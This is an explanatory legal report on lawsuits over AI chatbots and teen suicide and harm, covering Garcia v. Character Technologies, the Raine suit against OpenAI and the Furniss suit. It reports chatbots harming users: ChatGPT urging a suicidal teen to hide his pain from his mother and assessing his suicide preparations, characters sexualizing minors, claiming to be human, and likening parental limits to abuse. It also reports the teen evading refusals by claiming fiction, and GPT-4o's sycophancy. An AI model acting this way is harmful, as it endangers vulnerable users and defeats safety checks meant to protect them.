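Conway distinguished the app from what its characters wrote. She relied partly on a 2022 case in which a Florida trial court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product. The plaintiff in that case had been hit by a Lyft driver and said the app's design had distracted the driver, so the claim did not depend on any idea the app expressed. Conway similarly held that Character.AI is a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks,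 the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms.

That distinction works well for an age check, which is separate from any conversation, but less well for the characters' mannerisms. When a character stutters, writes "Uhm" or insists it is real, the company's design choice reaches the user as words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. At trial, Garcia would have had to prove that, for example by showing that an age check would have kept Sewell out or that a less humanlike character would not have drawn him in so deeply.

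### Free speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. They said the characters' output is speech that users have a right to receive, and likened it to conversations with video-game characters and posts on social media, both of which the law protects. The news report *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have* adds that their lawyers warned that losing would have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry.

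Garcia's lawyers answered that a company cannot rely on its users' rights. Conway disagreed and found that Character Technologies could argue on its users' behalf. She wrote that courts have long let sellers defend their customers' rights, and cited a 1976 Supreme Court case in which a beer vendor challenged a law that stopped young men, but not young women, from buying weak beer.

Character.AI still had to show that its chatbots' output was speech. Conway wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM is a large language model). The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, plot and dialogue, so the defendants had to show that a chatbot's output is expressive for similar reasons, not just that chatbots resemble games. Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech"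 at that stage. She found that the company could argue that users have a right to receive the chatbots' speech, which she called "purported". The news report is wrong to say she found that users have this right.

She relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it has an AI tool decide which posts are "hateful" and remove them. The comparison is imperfect because Barrett was writing about software that removes other people's posts, while Character.AI writes dialogue for characters with names and personalities, which is closer to fiction. Unlike a novelist, though, nobody at Character Technologies chose the lines the Daenerys chatbot wrote to Sewell.

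The free-speech group FIRE calls Conway's analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and says that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism has some force, since the ruling put off the hardest question. But the defendants had asked Conway to dismiss the whole case before the evidence was in, and she found that they hadn't explained their argument fully enough to justify that. She left them free to make it again with a fuller explanation.

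Conway's order does not discuss another common defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Garcia tries to rule it out in her complaint by arguing that the company, not its users, produces the characters' replies. To demonstrate this, a tester created a character and specified that she would never kiss anyone, but the character kissed the tester within a few exchanges. Another character, set up never to swear, supplied a list of swear words on request. These tests show that a user's instructions do not reliably control a character, though they may have some effect, since the same character hesitated before swearing in a second conversation.

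### Google and the founders

Garcia sued Google because the technology and its inventors came from there. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, an early chatbot model. According to the complaint, they wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies. Google began supplying the company with computing power in May 2023. In August 2024, it licensed the company's model and rehired both men in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Garcia alleges that the start-up let Google develop a product that it considered too risky to release under its own name.

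Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Conway let two theories against Google proceed. Under one, Google had supplied a component, and a component maker can be liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into a product and the integration makes the product defective. Conway said this theory would fail if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google" and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services.

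Shazeer later contradicted part of this under oath. In an August 2025 declaration, also attached to Garcia's statement, he said that the company had built a new model without any of Google's trade secrets, code or data, and that most of its computing power through March 2023 had come from Microsoft and Oracle. If he was right about the model, that part of the component theory was much weaker. The point about computing power would have helped Google less, because Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and Google's cloud deal followed a month later.

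The other theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. For knowledge, Conway pointed to allegations that Google's own researchers had reported on LaMDA's dangers. For substantial help, she noted that Google had tailored its services to the start-up's needs. That distinguished the case from a 2023 one in which the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for helping the Islamic State, which had used the platform as anyone could. The theory is weakest on knowledge, because Google's researchers may have understood the risks of LaMDA without Google knowing what Character.AI was writing to teenagers two years later.

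The founders mainly argued that a Florida court had no power over them because they were Californians who did no business in the state. Garcia conceded that the usual grounds for jurisdiction did not apply, but argued that the company was their "alter ego", meaning they controlled it so completely, and used it so improperly, that its dealings in Florida counted as theirs. Conway refused to dismiss the founders from the case and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on this argument.

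Shazeer renewed his motion that August. He described Character.AI as an ordinary company with a board, outside accountants and about 150 employees by the time he left, and said he had been a minority shareholder since an investment round in March 2023. He also denied founding it to escape Google's safety rules. Garcia's lawyers called him the majority shareholder and sole director, and cited his remark about launching as fast as possible, which Garcia repeated to senators the following week. The remark is clearer evidence of haste than of misuse of the company. Shazeer's lawyers argued that even reckless conduct is not enough to establish such misuse under Florida law.

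### Suicide and legal causation

To win damages for Sewell's death, Garcia would have had to show that the defendants' conduct contributed to it and that the link was close enough for the law to hold them responsible. Suicide cases often fail on the second requirement, called proximate cause. Courts have traditionally tended to regard suicide as a person's own independent act, which breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the death. The main exceptions involve hospitals, jails and others with custody of the person.

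Conway addressed the issue as a question of duty. The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and so owed him no duty of care. Florida law does not hold a defendant liable for someone else's suicide without such a duty, which can arise from taking custody or control of the person. Garcia's lawyers conceded that nobody at the company had physical custody of Sewell but argued that its control over the app was enough. Conway noted that they cited no authority for this.

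Conway found a duty on another ground. Under a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision, anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm must take precautions against it if they can control it. Garcia had alleged in detail that the defendants knew about the dangers. Conway held that, if that was true, they created such a risk when they released Character.AI to the public.

Conway did not decide whether Sewell's suicide was an independent cause of his death. Her finding on duty would have helped Garcia with that question, because a later act is less likely to break the chain of causation if the defendant could have foreseen it. But a duty requires only a foreseeable risk to people in general, while a jury deciding proximate cause would have had to consider how this particular death came about.

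In their September 2025 brief, Garcia's lawyers argued that causation is a question of fact for a jury, and that the judge should not settle it while they were still gathering evidence, which they could do until May 2026. The law did not require them to prove that the chatbot was the only cause. The complaint calls the app's design "a substantial factor", and a jury could have accepted that while also believing that Sewell was depressed for other reasons. The defendants could have pointed to his diagnosis, his trouble at school and the loss of his phone five days earlier. But the loss of the phone could also have supported Garcia's case, since his journal suggests that he missed the chatbot, Dany.

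### The claims that fell

Conway dismissed one claim outright, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for this claim, and Sewell interacted with the characters only through a screen. Conway added that even if the conduct had been outrageous enough, it was directed at Sewell, and his mother was not present. Alphabet also left the case, at Garcia's request.

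Some of the claims survived only narrowly. The negligence per se claim relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity live online for a child under 16. The two sides disagreed about whether the quoted chats did that, but neither explained why, so Conway let the claim continue. The defendants also argued that nobody had been unjustly enriched, because Sewell had received premium features for his money. Conway was not ready to say that access to the app was adequate payment for his personal data. The defendants opposed the deceptive trade practices claim on the ground that no deception had harmed him, but Conway pointed to the allegation that he believed Daenerys was real.

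In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the ruling would encourage more lawsuits. He thought early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope", but that the lawsuits might also overwhelm the AI industry. His caution about early wins is fair, since the ruling only allowed Garcia's lawsuit to proceed.

### The settlement

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle" (quoted in AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, 2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the settlement covered all the remaining defendants, who also settled four other cases. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court then dismissed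 Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or, with good cause, reopen the case.

The terms are not public, as the Associated Press (2026) also found, so it is not known what Garcia received or whether the defendants promised to change anything. Besides money, her complaint sought filters for harmful content, warnings that the app was unsuitable for minors, limits on the use of children's data, and the deletion of models trained on data the company had obtained improperly.

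The case settled before a jury could consider whether Character.AI was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death or what Google knew. The settlement also left Conway's May ruling on the free-speech question in place. Other courts may find her reasoning persuasive, but a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind them. As FIRE notes, a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. A settlement normally removes the chance to appeal later.

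### Character.AI's changes for minors

Around July 2024, before Garcia sued, Character.AI's age rating in Apple's app store rose from 12+ to 17+. Her lawyers noticed the change partly through one-star reviews from younger users who had lost access. They believe the company adjusted its content filters at about the same time.

The filters still let a lot through. In August 2024 a tester opened an account as a 13-year-old and talked to characters that the app recommended. In just under an hour, the filter stopped eight replies and displayed a notice each time, but other sexual messages appeared. In one conversation the tester wrote 80 words and the character wrote 4,135. The test shows that the newer filter could fail badly with an account that the company had reason to think belonged to a child, but because the plaintiff's side designed and ran it, it cannot show how often an ordinary teenager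 would have seen such messages.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced its largest change, a ban on open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18. The ban resembles the first safer design listed in Garcia's complaint, which was to restrict the product to adults, but it covers only open-ended chats. The announcement came a year after she sued and about six weeks after she testified. The timing suggests that the pressure had an effect, but it does not show how much was due to her lawsuit rather than the other suits, the hearing or the publicity.

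Garcia might not have been able to present these changes to a jury as evidence of fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a safety measure that a defendant adopted after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to let companies make a product safer without creating evidence against themselves. A judge may still admit the change for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the defendant denies it. Garcia's lawyers had already made that argument about the new age rating.

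How well the limit works depends on whether the company can tell who is under 18. The app accepted the August 2024 tester's birth date, which was exactly 13 years before the day of the test, although the lawyers say such a date is a well-known sign of a false answer. Sewell would have been easier to identify as a minor if, as the complaint says, he mentioned his age in his chats. But he was also willing to open new accounts and try other people's devices, so a ban that relied on users to enter their age might not have stopped him for long.

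## Court records: the Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint* (2025) names three OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors the family could not yet identify. On 22 October the family's lawyers replaced it with Edelson PC's longer *First Amended Complaint*, which accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing safeguards. OpenAI answered on 25 November.

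The seven claims overlap with Garcia's and include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The Raines also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, partly because aiding or encouraging a suicide is a felony in the state. That crime requires a deliberate act, so harmful replies from software would probably not be enough unless people at the company acted deliberately.

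### From homework to daily talk of suicide

According to the amended complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. He asked about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs, compared universities, and in October studied California's driving rules. Late that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely, anxious and bored. His dog and his grandmother had recently died, and he felt nothing. He also wrote that life had no meaning, but that he lived for his family and wanted to see how their lives unfolded. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness, discussed the philosophy of meaninglessness and asked him more questions. The family's lawyers fault it for not suggesting that he see a professional, but a well-meaning adult might have answered similarly.

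In December Adam wrote to ChatGPT that he found it calming to know he could end his life if something went terribly wrong. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone, and that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". In the passage in the complaint, it does not suggest that he talk to anyone. By January, the family alleges, he was asking about methods and getting detailed answers, sometimes with crisis resources.

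On 10 March 2025 he asked whether ChatGPT considered him suicidal. It replied that he was describing suicidal ideation, and that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". The lawyers unfairly present this exchange as guidance and encouragement. The reply recognized the danger and supported his hesitation, although the quoted part again doesn't direct him to help.

The complaint describes four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April. Adam told ChatGPT about all of them and said that nobody else knew. After the second attempt, he sent a photograph of an injury and asked if people would notice, and ChatGPT suggested how to cover it. He then wrote that he had tried to let his mother see the mark and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT replied, "You're not invisible to me." After the third attempt, it warned him that he was in serious danger and suggested medical attention.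 A few hours later, he described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, and ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain for now. The exchange about leaving a sign in his room, which Hawley read out at the hearing, came minutes later.

Matthew Raine testified that he and his wife had no idea their son was suicidal. The complaint is consistent with that, but it shows that Adam's mental health had come up at home about two weeks before he died.

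The family alleges that on 6 April ChatGPT discussed suicide in aesthetic terms and praised Adam's plan as though it were a piece of writing. Adam talked about waiting until the first day of school. On 10 April he wrote that he did not want his parents to blame themselves and that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. ChatGPT answered that he did not owe them survival and offered to help him write a letter "before August". That night it helped him take alcohol from his parents' cabinet without waking them. Early on 11 April he sent a photograph of his preparations. ChatGPT acknowledged their purpose, assessed them and offered to improve them. He died within hours.

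In that last exchange, ChatGPT wrote that he had chosen 1 August as his date. He died almost four months before that date. OpenAI could argue that nothing in the earlier chats indicated that he would die that night, while the family could argue that the conversation helped turn a distant plan into an immediate one.

The complaint gives two dates for Adam Raine's conversation with ChatGPT about his parents. The introduction puts it five days before his death, but the detailed account puts it on 10 April, the day before he died. The chat logs should show which is correct.

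### The message counts

The count Raine gave senators matches the complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times, a ratio of about six to one. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own* describes a separate analysis by *The Washington Post*, which received Adam's account data from the family's lawyers.

| What was counted | Number | Who reported it |
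|---|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 | The family |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 | The family |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 | The family, citing OpenAI's moderation system |
| Flagged messages scoring over 50% | 181 | The family, citing the same system |
| Flagged messages scoring over 90% | 23 | The family, citing the same system |
| ChatGPT's warnings against suicide | 74 | *The Washington Post* |
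| ChatGPT's directions to seek help | More than 100 | OpenAI |

Raine's side almost certainly did the word counts, although the complaint attributes them to OpenAI's systems, which it says "tracked" the conversations in real time. In written answers to senators, Raine credited the family's own analysis of the chats. Tech Policy Press also quotes the same figures from the original complaint, which the family filed before OpenAI had to hand over any evidence.

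The moderation scores probably came from the family's side too. OpenAI's moderation system is a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a message or picture is to belong to a category such as self-harm. OpenAI also offers it to outside developers, so the lawyers could have run Adam's messages through it after his death. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not that anyone at the company received a warning while he was alive. Internal records obtained in discovery could show whether anyone did.

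The six-to-one ratio is weaker evidence than it sounds. On his busiest days, Adam sent more than 300 of the more than 650 messages exchanged, or about half. But ChatGPT's replies are usually much longer than the messages it receives, and a longer text has more room to repeat a word. The *Post* found that ChatGPT named one method 243 times, while the complaint reports 42 discussions of it, apparently by Adam. That ratio is also close to six to one, as one would expect if ChatGPT wrote more about whatever they were discussing. A count per thousand words would be a fairer comparison.

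Even a fair comparison would not measure encouragement, because the total includes both warnings and harmful replies. A reply urging Adam to hide his distress from his mother might not be counted at all. To measure encouragement, researchers would have to read each reply in context and record whether it, for example, discouraged suicide, gave neutral information, agreed with Adam or helped him. Ideally, two people would do this independently, without knowing which side had hired them. Neither the family nor OpenAI has published such an analysis.

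The flags are more useful because they show how visible the crisis was. They rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. His use also grew, so the increase doesn't show that a larger share of his messages concerned self-harm, and 196 of the 377 flagged messages scored 50% or less. Still, a company doesn't need a rising share to decide whether to step in, because 20 flags a week from one account is a lot. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory also recorded that he was 16.

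The family also alleges that the system can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, yet gave Adam's last photograph a score of 0%. That score supports the claim that the safeguards were defective, but it makes it harder to argue that OpenAI's systems identified the photograph as self-harm content and let the conversation continue, although ChatGPT's reply acknowledged what he was planning.

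### The design of GPT-4o

The Raines blame features of GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT during Adam's conversations, including memory, which saved details about a user and added them to the text the model received in later chats. OpenAI turned memory on by default and advertised it as a way to make ChatGPT more helpful. The complaint alleges that the feature stored Adam's age, his beliefs and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". The lawyers argue that these details made the replies feel intimate and gave the system the information it needed to recognize an emergency. The second argument is stronger because it depends on what the system had recorded rather than on how the replies made Adam feel.

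The complaint supports its account of GPT-4o's agreeable manner by quoting OpenAI's admission that the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was explaining an update that it released in late April 2025, two weeks after Adam died, and soon withdrew. The admission shows that OpenAI's training could make the model too agreeable, but it does not describe the version Adam used. His own chats are better evidence of how that version behaved.

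There is better evidence that safeguards weakened in long conversations. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as an exchange grows. In its example, ChatGPT first points to a hotline but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its rules. The Los Angeles Times (2025) also reported the admission. Safeguards probably weaken because, after hundreds of messages, an established tone and an earlier excuse can outweigh the model's training.

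The lawyers also cite test results from OpenAI's report on GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time in single-question tests, but only 73.5% of the time in tests with several rounds of conversation. The second set of tests may also have contained harder questions, so length may not explain the whole drop. The report came out in August 2025, so it doesn't show when OpenAI first learned of the problem. The amended complaint later calls the company's emphasis on long conversations a "distraction", saying ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even at the start of one.

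The complaint relies mainly on press reports and former employees for its claim that OpenAI shortened safety testing. It alleges that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to present a rival model, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. One employee said that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." Two leading safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days. This is good evidence of haste, but the team that described its testing as squeezed assesses catastrophic risks, and the complaint does not identify a cancelled test that would have caught ChatGPT's failures with a suicidal teenager.

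### The changed rules on suicide

The amended complaint's main addition concerns OpenAI's written rules. In guidelines from July 2022, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for certain content, including self-harm, with an answer such as "I can't answer that." On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI introduced the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In it, OpenAI told ChatGPT to let users in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". The family says that in February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking "extra care in risky situations".

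The wording is public, so it is hard to dispute that the rules changed. Their requirements are less clear than the family's lawyers suggest. The lawyers say the 2022 guidelines banned any discussion of suicide, but the text they quote bans content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which does not obviously cover a teenager's admission that he feels hopeless. The complaint itself says that the May 2024 rules still required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, and that the February version said it "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

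Many of the replies to Adam would therefore have broken the rules in force when ChatGPT wrote them. That may still be a design defect, since a product that ignores its maker's safety rules can be dangerous. But it is hard to reconcile with the allegation that ChatGPT was working exactly as OpenAI intended. The family has a stronger argument against the instruction to stay in the conversation, because ChatGPT followed it repeatedly in the chats.

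The dates also complicate the family's argument. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly four months after OpenAI dropped the 2022 guidelines. By the family's account, ChatGPT was already giving him information about methods in January, before the February revision. His use grew from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March, which the lawyers link to the new rules, but his condition was also worsening over those months, which could explain the increase. A revised document also changes a model's behavior only once OpenAI retrains the model or alters its instructions, and the complaint does not establish when OpenAI did either.

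TIME (2025) reports that the changes move the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages the family receives, and that the lawyers must prove OpenAI knew about the risks and disregarded them. *News Alert* (2025), a summary written from the family's side, says OpenAI removed the safeguards "both times to increase user engagement". That reason does not appear in the published rules. The complaint also alleges that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises among users, but only "on information and belief", meaning the family believes this but does not yet have proof.

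OpenAI could have had a better motive, since a flat refusal may make a suicidal person feel turned away, a problem Garcia raised in her answers to senators. The complaint cites an open letter by clinicians, who recommended a different approach from either of OpenAI's. They wanted ChatGPT to say at once that it is not human and cannot give the support the user needs, and then direct the user to a trusted person or to 988.

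The Raines' lawyers note that ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and song lyrics. This supports their claim that OpenAI could have built firmer refusals. It does not show that the company was ending whole conversations over copyright, which the complaint also alleges. In an example about a picture that broke the content policy, ChatGPT refuses and then asks if it can help with something else.

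### OpenAI's defence and the family's replies

The family's account gives some support to OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The Oman Observer carried a report that Matthew Raine had seen helpline messages "again and again" in the chats, especially when Adam asked for specific information. The *Post*'s lower count of 74 covers warnings against suicide, and OpenAI may also be counting other suggestions to seek help.

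The family replies that the referrals were perfunctory and that ChatGPT showed Adam how to get past them. The complaint describes a March exchange in which ChatGPT said it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing. When it later resisted a question and gave him crisis resources, he said he was building a character, and it answered. ChatGPT had suggested that excuse, and his earlier messages gave plenty of reason to doubt it, although OpenAI can fairly say that he deceived the system. The high number of referrals also helps the family in one respect, because it means that the software repeatedly detected danger and that its usual response was not working.

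OpenAI also argues that Adam was at risk long before he used ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law, the company said in its filing that he told ChatGPT he had shown several major risk factors for years, including recurring suicidal thoughts. The complaint supports this by quoting his message about being suicidal since he was about 11. He also wrote on 10 March that he had come close to an attempt many times. This is OpenAI's strongest point on causation, because a jury would have to consider whether he might have died even without ChatGPT.

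Like Garcia, the Raines allege only that the chatbot was a "substantial factor" in their son's death, and that OpenAI should have foreseen that vulnerable teenagers would turn to ChatGPT. A person already at risk can be easier to harm, and the law does not excuse a defendant just because the victim was fragile. The Raines also have evidence that Garcia lacked. She relied mainly on the chatbot's emotional influence and an ambiguous last exchange, while they allege that ChatGPT gave their son practical help on the night he died.

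The company's most criticized argument is that Adam broke its terms of use. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes the filing, in which OpenAI blamed the death, to the extent that it had any "cause", on his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" in a press statement, PC Gamer reported. He said OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work.

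Edelson's reply is persuasive on foreseeability because OpenAI had written rules for conversations with suicidal users. In California, a user's misuse of a product generally defeats a claim completely only if the maker could not reasonably have expected it, although a jury can reduce damages for the user's share of the fault. The consent rule may not help OpenAI much either, because Adam's parents knew that he used ChatGPT for school and California lets minors cancel most contracts. Still, a jury could give some weight to the difference between ordinary use and using false pretences to get past a safeguard.

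### The dispute over selective quotation

OpenAI's remaining objection is that the family quoted Adam's chats out of context. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company says the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats and that its own filing adds context, including "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them.

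The amended complaint offers some support for this objection, because it quotes ChatGPT's damaging replies word for word but summarizes the protective ones. For the March exchange in which Adam wrote that he would kill himself that night, the lawyers quote several of his messages but describe ChatGPT's replies only as "gentle suggestions to reach out for help". In the exchange about the fictional character, they put ChatGPT's refusal and crisis resources into a short bracketed note, then quote the harmful answer that followed.

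They also quote the last exchange at different lengths. The main account stops after ChatGPT tells Adam he is tired of being strong in a world that has not met him halfway. A later passage continues the reply, in which ChatGPT asks him to talk "before you lean into anything final" and asks what he is feeling. The lawyers describe this as part of its "final words of encouragement". The longer version reads more like a weak attempt to delay him. But it does not direct him to a person or a crisis line, and it follows an assessment of his preparations that context is unlikely to excuse.

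More context might explain why ChatGPT advised Adam against confiding in his mother that day, for example if he had said she reacted badly. Context would be less likely to justify asking him not to leave a sign that could have led someone to stop him.

The family has since favoured more disclosure, which weakens any suggestion that it is hiding the rest. OpenAI wrote in a 17 December 2025 update that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision about the public record. The family's lawyers had also given the *Post* the account data.

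### Where the case stands

The Raines' case has since become part of a larger proceeding. Some of the other plaintiffs asked for one judge to hear all the California suits, arguing that they involved the same product and defendants and probably the same defences. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another suit, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy heard the arguments on 30 January 2026 and granted the request on 3 February, according to *Order re* (Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco, 2026).

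The order lists 12 cases including the Raines', one fewer than the Daily Journal's count. Murphy left out another suit because the court had no confirmation of proper notice, which may explain the difference. He paused all the cases until a coordination judge took over. During the pause, the parties could not file new challenges to the complaints or ask the court to resolve disputes over evidence. OpenAI had already asked for a pause. The Raines had sued first, but coordination meant they had to wait for families whose cases had barely begun. Having one judge handle all the cases should, however, reduce the risk of conflicting rulings.

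OpenAI wrote afterwards that plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court they intended to file more cases. In October, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the lawyers behind four new suits expected those suits to join the proceeding. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a trial date, a settlement or a ruling on whether the Raines' claims can succeed.

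### OpenAI's changes for teenagers

In late September 2025 OpenAI launched the parental controls it had promised before the Senate hearing. A parent can link a teenager's account to their own, set hours of use, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of possible self-harm. The amended complaint appears to be wrong in saying that the controls do not alert parents to talk of suicide. Its criticism that the controls are optional is better founded, because they depend on parents knowing about them and setting them up. The Raines thought their son had a homework tool and might have seen no reason to do so. The complaint also cites a *Washington Post* reporter who got around the controls within minutes.

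In October, OpenAI set up an eight-member council on well-being and AI. The family's lawyers object that none of the members specializes in suicide prevention. Altman said that month that the company had reduced the serious mental-health risks, but he did not say how it had measured the improvement. He also said OpenAI would relax restrictions for most users, and he promised a ChatGPT with more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o, and erotica for verified adults from December.

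OpenAI added age prediction in January 2026. The system estimates from a person's use of ChatGPT whether they are under 18, and applies stricter settings if it thinks they are. Adults it misjudges can prove their age. Unlike parental controls, age prediction can give a teenager some protection without a parent doing anything. Adam would probably have been easy to identify as a minor, since ChatGPT had allegedly stored his age. But the stricter settings would have helped him only if they had kept working through months of conversation.

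The Raines are asking the court to require age verification, parental consent for minors, refusals that users cannot get around, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, reports to parents, and quarterly checks by an independent monitor.

Matthew Raine wanted GPT-4o withdrawn. OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, but users complained, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. Adam had been a paying subscriber. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that few people still chose it.

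California limits the use of later safety measures as evidence, but the state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that this limit does not apply to strict product liability claims. The Raines could therefore try to use some of these changes to show a jury that ChatGPT's earlier design was defective.

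## The wider set of lawsuits over harm to teenagers

Mandi Furniss sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google on 9 December 2024, seven weeks after Garcia did. She filed in federal court in the Eastern District of Texas, where the two sides spent much of 2025 arguing over whether the case belonged in court at all. They settled before any judge ruled on whether Character.AI was defective. The screenshots in her complaint are still the best way to check her Senate testimony.

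### The Texas chats

Furniss's lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, call her son J.F. in their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024). He was 15 when he began using Character.AI and 17 when she sued. She searched his phone in September 2023 and found nothing. In early November she took it while he was asleep and found a message in which he urged a younger sibling to download the app and attached a screenshot of a chat critical of their parents.

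The best-known exchange concerns his phone limits. Fox News quotes the beginning, in which a character reacted with dismay to "a daily 6 hour window". The character then wrote that it was sometimes not surprised to see news stories like "child kills parents after a decade of physical and emotional abuse". It said limits like his made it understand a little why this happens, and that it had no hope for his parents.

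Furniss told senators that the chatbots had described killing her and her husband as an "understandable response" to the limits. That is slightly stronger than the screenshot, in which the character claimed to understand such killings only "a little" and did not say that J.F. would be justified. Her lawyers went further in the complaint, writing in the introduction that the chatbot presented the killing as a "reasonable response" and in a heading that Character.AI encouraged J.F. to murder his parents. The message contains no instruction, so the headline of Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), that a chatbot "hinted" at killing, is more accurate. Even so, the character compared a limit on phone use to ten years of abuse, in a conversation with a boy who punched, kicked and bit his mother that autumn when she took his phone.

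The lawyers describe the limit as two hours of free time a day, while the character mentions six. The rule may have changed, or J.F. may have described it differently. Accounts also differ on which character presented self-harm as a loving secret. Furniss told Hawley it was a version of Billie Eilish, but the complaint attributes the message to a character called Shonie. In the complaint, the Billie Eilish character calls J.F. a "spoiled kid" and urges him to "just do something about" his parents, without saying what. These discrepancies do not change what the chatbots wrote, but they are a reason to rely on the screenshots over anyone's summary.

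The complaint also includes a protective reply that Furniss left out of her prepared statement. One character asked J.F. to promise not to hurt himself again and told him to "call a hotline or something" first. The lawyers say such replies were rare and that the app had no consistent way of responding to a child who mentioned self-harm. The claim of inconsistency is easier to believe than the broader claim that Character.AI set out to turn J.F. against his family, because it fits both the good reply and the bad ones.

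Some of the less dramatic messages are better evidence of how the chats affected J.F. He wrote that his parents "tend to be overprotective to a degree". A character corrected him, calling them "way too protective" and saying that they would not let him grow up. The exchange shows both his original complaint and how the reply made it more extreme.

The complaint is weaker on dates. The family's lawyers say that J.F. downloaded the app around April 2023 and declined soon afterwards. In a court filing that A.F. attached to her Senate statement, Character Technologies says that it did not release a mobile app until 23 May 2023, and that J.F. created the account at issue on 1 July. The company's lawyers accept that he may have used the service earlier or had other accounts, and no court settled the dates. If he started in July, part of his decline may have come first, since his family dates the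 change only to around the summer.

B.R., the 11-year-old girl whose mother joined the suit, had allegedly used Character.AI from age nine and seen "hypersexualized content". The company pointed out that the complaint does not identify any message she received, which made her part of the case much harder to assess.

### Arbitration and the $100 cap

Character Technologies asked the Texas court on 10 March 2025 to send both children's claims to arbitration. According to its motion, J.F. had to tick a box accepting the terms of service before he could open his account. A note near the top of those terms said users gave up the right to a judge or jury. J.F. had signed up with a false name and a disguised email address.

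A contract with a minor is usually valid until the minor cancels ("disaffirms") it. Furniss did this for her son in the complaint. The company mainly argued that the judge could not decide whether the cancellation worked, because the terms left "all issues" to the arbitrator, including whether the arbitration clause was enforceable. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that judges must generally enforce such a provision unless a party challenges it specifically, and Furniss had challenged the whole contract. Two federal appeals courts had already applied this rule to minors. A teenager who says he was too young to accept a contract may therefore have to make that argument to the arbitrator instead of a judge.

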